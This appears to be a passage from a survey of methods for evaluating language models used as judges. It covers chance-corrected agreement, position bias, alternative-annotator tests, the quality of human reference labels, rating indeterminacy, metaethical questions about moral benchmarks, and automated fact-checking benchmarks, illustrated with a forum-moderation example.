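Norman and colleagues' main finding is a large gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge, but it was only 0.511, even though the model agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time. The gap on MT-Bench averaged 38.6 points across all 21 judges, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The researchers conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute the size of the gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they say raise the agreement expected by chance.

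This explanation is inconsistent with the formula. Solving it for chance agreement gives pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ), which for Gemini 3.1 Pro is (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or 0.69. Balanced labels would produce much lower chance agreement. Two raters who spread their labels evenly over three options agree by chance a third of the time, a figure the paper gives, and with two options they agree half the time. To reach 0.69, both would have to give about four fifths of their labels to the same option.

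The likely cause is ties, since the human experts on MT-Bench could call two answers equally good. The paper's agreement figure leaves out every item the humans called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them. The paper doesn't say this directly, but it lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B and Tie and uses a three-way chance rate to explain the kappas. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement over all items rather than 84.9%.

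Older results on the same benchmark fit this reading well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported GPT-4's agreement with human experts both ways. It was 85% without ties and 66% with them. (The match is not exact, because they also counted it as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its mind after they swapped the two answers.)

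The other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, provide a second check because exactly one answer in each pair is correct. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is one half, so the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the judge's error rate. The predicted gaps average about 21 points on JudgeBench and 9 on RewardBench, close to the observed 24 and 10. On MT-Bench without ties, the predicted gap is 17 points, less than half the observed 38.6.

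Keeping ties lowers judges' scores because judges rarely declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie, including cases where both answers were poor, on 4.25% of single-turn questions, so nearly every human tie becomes a disagreement. Missing ties is a weakness if the operator needs to know when two answers are equally good, but it is different from getting the right answer by luck. If we drop ties from both measures and assume balanced labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa would be about 0.70. Reporting kappa next to raw agreement is still good advice, provided that both cover the same items.

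### Why the rankings change

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 models moved by at least four places. By the paper's own ranking, only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three throughout.

Part of this is noise. The 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench range only from 0.376 to 0.511, so neighbours in the ranking are less than 0.01 apart on average. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error on each kappa at about ±0.03. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, so differences between models are much easier to see. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

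MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it can identify the correct answer. JudgeBench is therefore more relevant to checking the factual claims that Kim and colleagues derive from ethical principles. Llama 3.3 70B looks respectable on preferences, but its kappa of 0.283 on correctness is not much better than guessing.

### Repeating the same mistake

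To measure repeatability, Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items and computed Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, treating each run as a separate rater. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. They showed every pair in both orders, so a judge that chooses only by quality should pick the first position exactly as often as the second.

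Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias, 0.192 on a measure that is 0 for an unbiased judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, had a bias of only 0.002.

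The exact size of the bias is less certain. The paper defines it as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that favour the first position. But if a judge always picks a winner and judges every pair in both orders, that distance cannot be more than half the share of verdicts that flip. For Qwen 3 8B, the limit would be about 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192. The calculation may include ties, or the published figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they clearly show that order matters.

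Flip rates also measure inconsistency that position bias does not, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the bias score. Minimax M2.7 flipped on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B, yet its position bias was just 0.020. Some of its flips probably had nothing to do with order, since its repeatability was the lowest in the group, at 0.888.

Zheng and colleagues suggested asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. This removes the advantage of position, but it produces no winner for pairs where the verdict flips. It also doesn't help with a judge that reads one comment at a time, as on the forum, because there is no pair to swap.

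### Can a judge stand in for a human rater?

The forum cannot tell from these measures whether it can replace a moderator, because moderators also disagree with one another. Even a good moderator would not match the majority every time, and a kappa of 0.60 could be better or worse than the typical moderator's. Zheng and colleagues found that, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The researchers concluded from this comparison that such models could replace human judges.

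Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For the forum, it would work like this:

1. Set one moderator aside.
2. On each comment, compare how well the judge and the absent moderator agree with the remaining moderators.
3. Compute the share of comments on which the judge does at least as well as the absent moderator, and the share on which the moderator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
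4. Check whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the moderator's share minus a margin, ε. If so, the judge "wins" against that moderator.
5. Repeat this for every moderator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin is there because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the margin is largest when those people are experts. The lower cost may be a good reason to accept a worse judge, but it isn't evidence that the judge is as good as they are.

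The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. With margins below 0.05, all the models examined failed on nearly every dataset, and with margins above 0.3 nearly all passed. At the recommended margins, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompting.

MT-Bench was among the datasets where no model passed the test without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 68% of the time, slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other, but it did not win against any expert. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because the sample had only 120 items with about two raters each, so setting one rater aside usually left just one person to compare with. Calderon and colleagues warn that the test is less reliable with two raters.

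Rare violations cause a more serious problem. Suppose three moderators agree on all of the forum's 1,000 comments, and the silent judge, which never flags anything, takes the test. It ties with each moderator on the 950 harmless comments and loses on the 50 insults, so its share is 0.95 and each moderator's is 1.00. The 0.05 difference is within the 0.1 margin, so the judge passes.

Something similar happened with SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries. On one aspect, the human raters gave the top score 89% of the time. The model Mistral-v3 also gave the top score very often and passed, although its scores across the dataset correlated only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to items with rare labels. A forum would need this correction and should also report sensitivity.

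The test also assumes that the human raters are good. If they are careless, a mediocre judge can beat them, so the researchers recommend using experts where possible and always reporting how well the raters agree.

### Raters who share no items

The original test compares the judge with particular people, each of whom must label a fair number of items. But crowd workers may label only a handful of items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that needs only three or more human labels per item, whoever they come from.

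Their AltRA-Test compares panels instead of people. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a second panel by replacing one label per item with the judge's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. The program repeats this several hundred times to see how much the difference varies. The judge passes only if these repeats show, with 95% confidence, that any drop from the human panel's alpha to the mixed panel's is smaller than a margin:

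ε = c(1 − Rₕ)

Rₕ is the human panel's alpha, and c is normally 0.1. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay convincingly above 0.56. For panels of more than three, the margin shrinks in proportion.

Because alpha corrects for chance, the silent judge no longer passes. If three moderators agreed perfectly, replacing one moderator's verdicts with the judge's would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48, and the margin would be zero.

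Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the true labels. With 200 items, 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the humans passed, but fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate judges still passed. They could also check the test on one real dataset, a collection of small photographs with independent labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human rater there, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when an item has one clear answer, but recognising an object in a photograph is very different from recognising an insult.

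Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt. The number rose to 95 when the researchers counted each judge's best prompt, but trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. With the standard prompt, every judge passed on rating restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating the severity of hate speech, the task closest to the forum's.

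A pass can mislead in several ways:

- **The humans barely agree.** The margin grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass once the human alpha falls below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall short of that, including one on which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural, where the human alpha was 0.01.
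- **The judge and the humans make the same mistakes.** Shared errors look like agreement. The original test has this weakness too, and no test that relies only on human labels can avoid it.
- **A minority sees things differently.** On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test pooled all 123 raters. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, though only narrowly, and 13 separate tests give a judge more chances to fail.

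The test also doesn't match how operators usually use a judge. It replaces one label in three, but a forum that adopts a judge will probably let it decide alone. Two moderators on a panel can outvote a judge that misreads sarcasm, but the same judge would get every sarcastic comment wrong if it decided alone.

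## What a judge's answer is compared with

Every figure for the forum's judge depended on the moderators' labels being right. If the moderators overlooked 19 insults that the judge flagged, half of its 38 apparent false positives were correct, and its precision was 76% instead of 51%. If instead the moderators and the judge both overlooked another 30 insults, the judge caught only 40 out of 80, and its sensitivity was 50% instead of 80%. The counts alone would not reveal either mistake.

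### Six kinds of reference label

The forum could compare a judge's answers with any of the following:

| Reference label | Example | What a match can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcome | The member stopped posting for a month | The prediction came true | What would have happened if the moderators had acted differently |
| Document | Council minutes record the library's closure | The claim agrees with the record | Whether the record is right and complete |
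| Expert ruling | The head moderator calls a comment an insult | The judge decided as this expert did | Whether another expert would agree |
| Adjudicated panel | Three moderators label a comment separately, then discuss their differences | The judge shares the panel's considered view | Mistakes that the whole panel makes |
| Crowd majority | Most of ten members call a comment an insult | The judge sides with most of these people | Whether the majority is right, and how large the minority is |
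| Full spread of answers | Six members say "insult" and four say "fine" | The judge can predict how opinion divides | Which side is right, and what the forum should do |

Outcomes depend least on anyone's opinion, but they exist only for things that happen. This is a problem for the test propositions of Kim and colleagues. For example, no city is likely to let every ambulance use its siren on every trip to test how drivers react.

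An expert's ruling is sometimes evidence of the right answer and sometimes decides what the right answer is. For example, an expert can be wrong about whether a council closed a library, but a forum's head moderator may have the authority to decide what the forum's own rule covers.

Experts, including professional fact-checkers, often disagree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when users dispute their claims. Two experts used the same written guide to sort the responses into four categories, according to what happened to the chatbot's original claim. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.54 (kappa). The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did almost as well against the first expert, with a kappa of 0.52. The researchers suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions between categories, not in the judge. But the judge gave the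 same answer as the experts in only 44.9% of the cases where the two experts agreed, so their disagreement doesn't explain all of its errors. Its agreement with the experts rose to 85.2% when the question was only whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

Combining several people's answers reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), people rated how technical and how helpful a model's answers were, with three ratings per answer. The judge's scores correlated better with the average rating than the individual raters' scores did with each other. The researchers think this is probably because averaging smooths out individual noise. A person compared with an average would have the same advantage. The test by Calderon and colleagues avoids this problem because it holds the judge and the human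 to the same standard.

### Accuracy or only agreement

Medical tests raise the same difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends using the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. If a manufacturer compares a new test with anything less, the guidance recommends calling the results of the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Under this convention, many published accuracy figures for learned judges would count only as agreement.

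The FDA also says that the reference standard should take no account of the new test's results. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of whether language models invent software features that don't exist, did not follow this. The researchers first labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed, and the judge matched 94% of the revised labels. Since they revisited only the disagreements, the revision could raise agreement but not lower it, and any mistakes they shared with the judge stayed in the data. The judge may still be good, since on a separate question it matched 29 of 30 labels that the researchers had assigned without seeing its answers.

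If the best method is too expensive to use on every case, the FDA suggests using it on all the disagreements and on a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the estimates. The forum could do this by asking a senior moderator to reread both groups of comments without knowing the judge's answers.

### Why people disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a human label as a measurement with several sources of error:

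Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Y is the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors. β comes from the item, which may be ambiguous or hard to read. ρ comes from the person's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of expertise, and σ from passing conditions such as tiredness.

A bigger crowd does not always produce a better label. In the formula, averaging over many people removes σ, and it removes ρ if their tendencies lean in different directions, but it does not remove β, because everyone is reading the same item. If almost everyone mistakes a sarcastic insult for praise, asking a thousand more people will only make the forum more confident in the wrong label.

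The formula also assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues offer a second version for subjective tasks, where the true label may differ from person to person. The forum therefore has to work out why its moderators disagree, because careless errors, vague instructions and reasonable differences of opinion need different remedies.

Careless errors are the easiest to deal with, since people can often spot their own. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They explained their labels and later checked them, and a label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it then rejected it. This procedure catches careless errors, but not misunderstandings that the annotator still holds when checking.

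Vague instructions produce disagreement even among careful people. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), annotators marked language models' answers to riddles. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.41 on which of 13 types it belonged to. *CulturalRiddles* attributes the lower agreement mostly to its guideline, which did not clearly separate, for example, "hallucinated" answers from those that merely named the wrong thing in the right category.

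More detailed instructions may help, but people also have to follow them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three language models that read the same long written definitions. When judging whether conversations about non-violent crime showed harmful intent, the humans were not unanimous in 301 cases per 1,000, and the models in 84. For harassment the rates were similar, at 43 and 38. The models' consistency is useful to an operator whose definitions change often, because a model rereads them every time. But agreement among models is weak evidence that they understood the definitions.

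People can reasonably differ even when they are careful and the instructions are clear. Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at why people disagreed about which of two chatbot answers was better. They differed in how much detail they wanted, which layout they liked, and whether they objected when the chatbot refused a request. Such differences seem to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of such comparisons in which people disagreed on more than 30% of the items. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error.

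These causes are hard to distinguish using only the labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with one human annotator at a time. In the more reliable datasets, the models agreed with the annotator about 89% of the time when two other people gave the text the same label, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The researchers infer that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. That is plausible, but difficult texts with a single right answer would produce the same pattern, because both people and models would often get them wrong.

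### When more than one answer is reasonable

"Only an idiot would believe this" doesn't name anyone, so a moderator could reasonably read it as an attack on the member who wrote the diet post or as a crude way of rejecting the claim. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks handle it badly because they use forced choice, where raters must pick one answer even if they find several reasonable. The alternative is to ask raters for every answer they find reasonable, a selection that Guerdan and colleagues call a response set.

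A forced choice can hide some of the answers a rater finds reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters pick "insult" for the remark about idiots and 60% pick "fine". If each rater accepts only the answer they picked, 40% consider "insult" reasonable. But the 60% may find both answers reasonable and pick "fine" to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, in which case all the raters consider "insult" reasonable. The forced-choice results are the same either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices generally can't reveal the response sets, even if raters never make mistakes. The exception is a task whose options cover every possible response set, such as one with a "maybe" for raters who accept both "yes" and "no".

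The answer format can also change which judge looks better, depending on whether everyone must pick one answer or can give every answer they accept. Imagine 100 comments, with 20 clear insults, 60 clearly harmless comments and 20 borderline ones. The raters all accept both "insult" and "fine" for the borderline comments, but choose "fine" if they have to pick one. Judge A labels five of the clear insults "fine" and never marks a borderline comment as a possible insult. Judge B accepts both answers for every borderline comment, but chooses "insult" if it has to pick one.

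| | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clear insults | Insult | Insult (15), fine (5) | Insult |
| 60 harmless comments | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| 20 borderline comments, pick one | Fine | Fine | Insult |
| 20 borderline comments, select all | Both | Fine | Both |
| Agreement with raters, pick one | | 95% | 80% |
| Agreement with raters, select all | | 75% | 100% |

Judge A scores higher under forced choice, and Judge B scores higher when raters and judges select every reasonable answer. The better judge for the forum depends on what the forum does with the verdicts. If it wants a moderator to see every comment that could reasonably count as an insult, it needs Judge B. If it deletes flagged comments automatically and asks the judge to pick one answer, Judge B would delete 20 comments that the raters would have left up.

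Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with real models. In an early version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments from the public Civil Comments dataset. The researchers wanted to know how often each model would agree with the human raters about whether to suppress a comment. In the main comparison, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would include "toxic" among the reasonable answers.

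The dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often raters would also have accepted the answer they did not pick. They varied this assumption with a parameter, β, from 0 to 0.4. The usual method selects the model that agrees most often with the majority label, which was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet was the best choice for β up to 0.2, but at 0.3 it made the same decision as the raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Sonnet's score was about a third lower, which fits the early version's headline figure of 34%.

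In the same results, one of the measures based on response sets, which Guerdan and colleagues favour, chose better judges than the usual method at 0.3 and 0.4, but much worse ones below that. At 0 it chose Mistral Small, which matched the raters' decisions on only 6% of comments, while Sonnet matched them on 61%. At 0.4, Mistral Small matched them on all the comments. Because one untested assumption can move a model's score from 6% to 100%, the experiment can't show which model is best, only that the answer may depend on something that forced-choice data doesn't record.

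The published study is much broader, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It found that the loss from the usual method is 31% in the worst case, which replaces the earlier figure of 34%.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the usual method worked about as well as the others when people and judges resolved their doubts in the same direction, for instance by both leaning towards "not toxic". It failed when they leaned in opposite directions, and this mattered more than fairly frequent rater errors. When raters had enough options to cover every response set, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without those options. The forum could therefore improve its labels with little effort by letting moderators answer "could be either".

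### What could make a moral label correct

Suppose a judge says it was wrong to write the remark about idiots, and 80% of the forum's members agree. Whether the judge is accurate depends on what makes a moral verdict correct, if anything does.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts. On the usual version of this view, the facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, so the judge is accurate if the remark really was wrong. The members' agreement is at best evidence of that, and even a unanimous panel of philosophers could be mistaken. In the FDA's terms, researchers can measure a judge's agreement with moral labels but can't directly measure its accuracy. They can still test the judge on cases they are very confident about, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. A judge that fails those cases is probably unreliable, but one that passes may still do badly on harder cases.

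LaCroix and Luccioni take a stricter view in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). They argue that anyone who builds a moral benchmark tacitly assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. They also argue that current benchmarks would fail even if moral realism were true, because a model's training examples differ from the situations in which it is used. This second argument is too broad, because it would also apply to medical tests and image classifiers. Researchers in those fields usually respond to the mismatch by testing on more realistic cases rather than concluding that testing is impossible.

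Another view is that a moral verdict is correct if careful and well-informed people would converge on it. A judge that condemns a remark is then accurate if such people would still condemn it after learning the facts and hearing the best arguments on both sides. Researchers can approximate these conditions with a panel, and can check whether its members agree more as they learn more. A realist can use the same panel, but will treat convergence only as evidence of the truth. Either way, the panel's agreement is worth little if it comes from a shared prejudice or changes with the wording of the question. Careful people may never converge on some questions, and on the convergence view those questions have no correct answer.

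A researcher can avoid these difficulties by asking only what a stated population thinks. If the population is the forum's members and the standard is a simple majority, the judge is accurate because 80% of them agree with it. Some relativists would say this agreement also makes the remark wrong for that community, while a realist would say it only shows what the community thinks.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix argues that researchers often confuse what is socially acceptable with what is ethical. His main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. An opponent of moral realism might reply that, without objective moral facts, social acceptability is the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers present facts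 about society as though they were facts about ethics. This is a fair criticism of how they describe their results, and they can easily address it by naming the population whose views they measured. Choosing that population is harder. The forum's members, its moderators and the people whom insults drove away might give different answers, and surveying them can't settle whose answer should count.

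There may also be no true moral verdicts. Error theorists believe that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but that no such facts exist, so "writing the remark was wrong" is false. A perfectly accurate judge would then reject every claim that an act is wrong, which nobody would want from a moderator. Traditional non-cognitivists believe that the judge's verdict only expresses an attitude, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Some later non-cognitivists call moral claims true, but mean little more than that they endorse them. On that view, an accuracy score would mainly measure how far the judge shares the attitudes of the people who wrote the labels.

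Ethics can be benchmarked even if moral realism is false, although LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that it can't because there would be no ground truth. People who reject objective moral facts can still accept that convergence or a community's verdict makes moral claims correct. Even if no moral claim is true, researchers can check whether a judge treats similar cases alike or agrees with a group they have named.

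A more modest option is to ask what a particular moral theory implies. A judge that says utilitarianism condemns the remark is accurate if the theory does condemn it, whether or not the theory is correct. Kim and colleagues do something similar when they state their principles first and leave only the application to be checked. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI moral reasoning, calls for shared datasets that link moral theories to their principles and show how to apply them. Each benchmark currently uses its own, which makes scores hard to compare. Experts would have to help write the shared datasets, and the standards philosophers write can also contain mistakes.

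## Judging whether a factual statement is true

A forum member writes that the town council closed the library in May, and a moderator gives a judge the council's minutes. The judge could decide whether the minutes support the claim or whether the council really closed the library. The two answers differ if the minutes contain a mistake or if the council reversed its decision before the closure took effect.

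Researchers often use "fact-checking" both for judging whether a statement is true and for judging whether a document supports it. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces the rankings for the widely used LLM-AggreFact benchmark, calls the second task "grounded factuality". The judge receives a document and a statement, and doesn't have to search for evidence or ask whether the document is right. But Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can be false even when its source fully supports it. Kim and colleagues' test propositions have to be true, and support from one document is only some evidence that they are.

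### The usual procedure

Most texts mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FActScore*, 2023) therefore split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They asked language models for biographies and checked each atomic fact against Wikipedia. A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that the chosen source supports. ChatGPT averaged 58%, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

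SAFE, a 2024 system, applies a similar procedure to the open web. Huang and colleagues describe the approach as extracting claims, searching for each one and comparing it with short snippets from the results. This is closer to judging truth, but the verdict still depends on what the search finds.

Suppose the forum member writes, "The council closed the library in May. It said there was no money left for staff." A typical system would work like this:

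1. Extract the claims, here one from each sentence.
2. Make each claim stand alone, so that "It said there was no money left for staff" becomes "The town council said there was no money left for library staff."
3. Find evidence, such as the minutes or a report in the local paper.
4. Give a verdict on each claim, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and combine the verdicts if the text needs a single score.

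Extracting a claim from a text can change its meaning. If a writer says that the council *might* close the library and the software drops "might", the judge will check a different claim. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) lists negation, quantities, time markers and modality (words such as "might") among the details that extraction must preserve.

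Splitting a text into separate claims can also hide errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that merges facts about different people called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every fact, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although it misleads anyone who reads it as one man's life. Checking individual claims also misses omissions, because they leave no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

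Many sentences are hard to understand out of context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, had a model read statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks without their documents, and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where the meaning of "this" is unclear. A system can replace the pronoun with a noun, but it may choose the wrong one. It may also need to add a date, since "the library is closed" can be true in June and false in September.

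Giving the judge the whole text avoids some of this guesswork but can bias the verdict. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked six models to check claims from chatbots' answers, with and without the rest of the answer. The four open models accepted far too many claims when given the full answer. For example, LLM-jp-4 called 54% of the claims "supported" without the full answer and 93% with it, although its instructions were to judge only the one claim. The full answer affected the two commercial models much less.

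The search for evidence can also fail. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims, first with a small set of evidence that human annotators had selected, then with the full collections of Wikipedia passages and archived web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. Letting the model plan further searches took more computation and did not recover the loss.

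The verdict may be wrong even when the judge has the right evidence. In the easy condition, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, and for 33 of them the judge had all the reference evidence. The judge left 15 of these 33 claims undecided. It decided the other 18, but the system's consistency rules overturned its verdicts. On one claim about Labor Day, the judge's reasoning correctly concluded "refuted", but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information". When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated all 293 requests word for word, 20 verdicts changed.

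A statement is harder to judge when sources conflict. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, discuss a post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. A widely shared headline supports the post, but the journal and epidemiologists say the study shows no such causal link. A judge that counts sources could side with the headline because more people repeated it. It is also hard to combine verdicts on the post's separate claims, because deaths may have risen even though the causal claim is false. Averaging the verdicts would rate the post half true even though its main claim is false.

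Averages can also make a judge look better than it is. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic version of FActScore, but this is the gap between a model's estimated overall score and its score from human raters. For ChatGPT's biographies, the human score was 58.3% and the best automatic estimate was 58.7%, which came from a checker whose wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. As a checker, ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its estimates tended to be too high. The forum needs correct verdicts on individual posts, so it should prefer ChatGPT despite its worse overall estimate.

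### How well judges recognize support

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets, with a total of 29,320 test claims. Its leaderboard scores judges by their balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

By mid-November 2026 the best systems scored just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for their own commercial product, GauntletScore, and 79.45% for the best published system, nimble-v4-max. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore is 78.47% to 80.53%, so Hobbs and Hinson rightly call the result a tie. The product puts questions about each part of a claim to two or three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson switched off its web search for the test, so the score measures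 only how well it recognizes support for a claim.

GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max tie overall only because of one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, which pairs news articles with summaries. GauntletScore scored 76.5% on it and nimble-v4-max 67.6%. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averaged 80.6% and GauntletScore 79.8%. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported test claims, and its labels are doubtful. Seo and colleagues corrected the labels in a sample from this dataset and removed ambiguous cases, which reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 47 to 21.

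Seo and colleagues also found that, of 1,749 claims from the 14 benchmarks, which include all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they cleaned up the data, the scores of the nine models they compared rose by 8 to 13 points, and MiniCheck, a small specialized model, fell from second place to fifth. This suggests that models are better at recognizing whether a source supports a claim than their leaderboard scores indicate. But the researchers rechecked only labels that at least one model had disputed with convincing reasoning, so mistakes shared by the models and the original annotators remain.

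Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GauntletScore reached 91% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, but only 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. The other leading systems scored at most 61% on ExpertQA, not far above guessing.

Two judges with similar average accuracy can make different mistakes. GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, accepted 89% and caught 67%, so its average was less than two points lower. An editor who has to investigate every flag might prefer the component model, while someone checking a drug leaflet might prefer GauntletScore.

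As on the forum, false alarms are common when violations are rare. On RAGTruth, the largest of the datasets, only 8% of the claims were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of these and accepted 85% of the supported claims, but about two thirds of the claims it flagged were supported.

### How well judges recognize truth

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on claims from chatbots' answers about politics and current events. The judge was built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the internet. Specialists with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 test claims. They agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39), and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The judge's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "true" and "false", was 0.69.

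Much of the disagreement was about how strict to be. Under the guidelines, experts were to answer "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and otherwise "true", even if the claim was ambiguous. One test claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could agree on what various governments had said and still disagree on whether this justified "most".

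The judge was stricter than the experts. The published averages imply that it rejected about 77% of the claims the experts called false, but also about 27% of those they called true. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in an identifiable way. For instance, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

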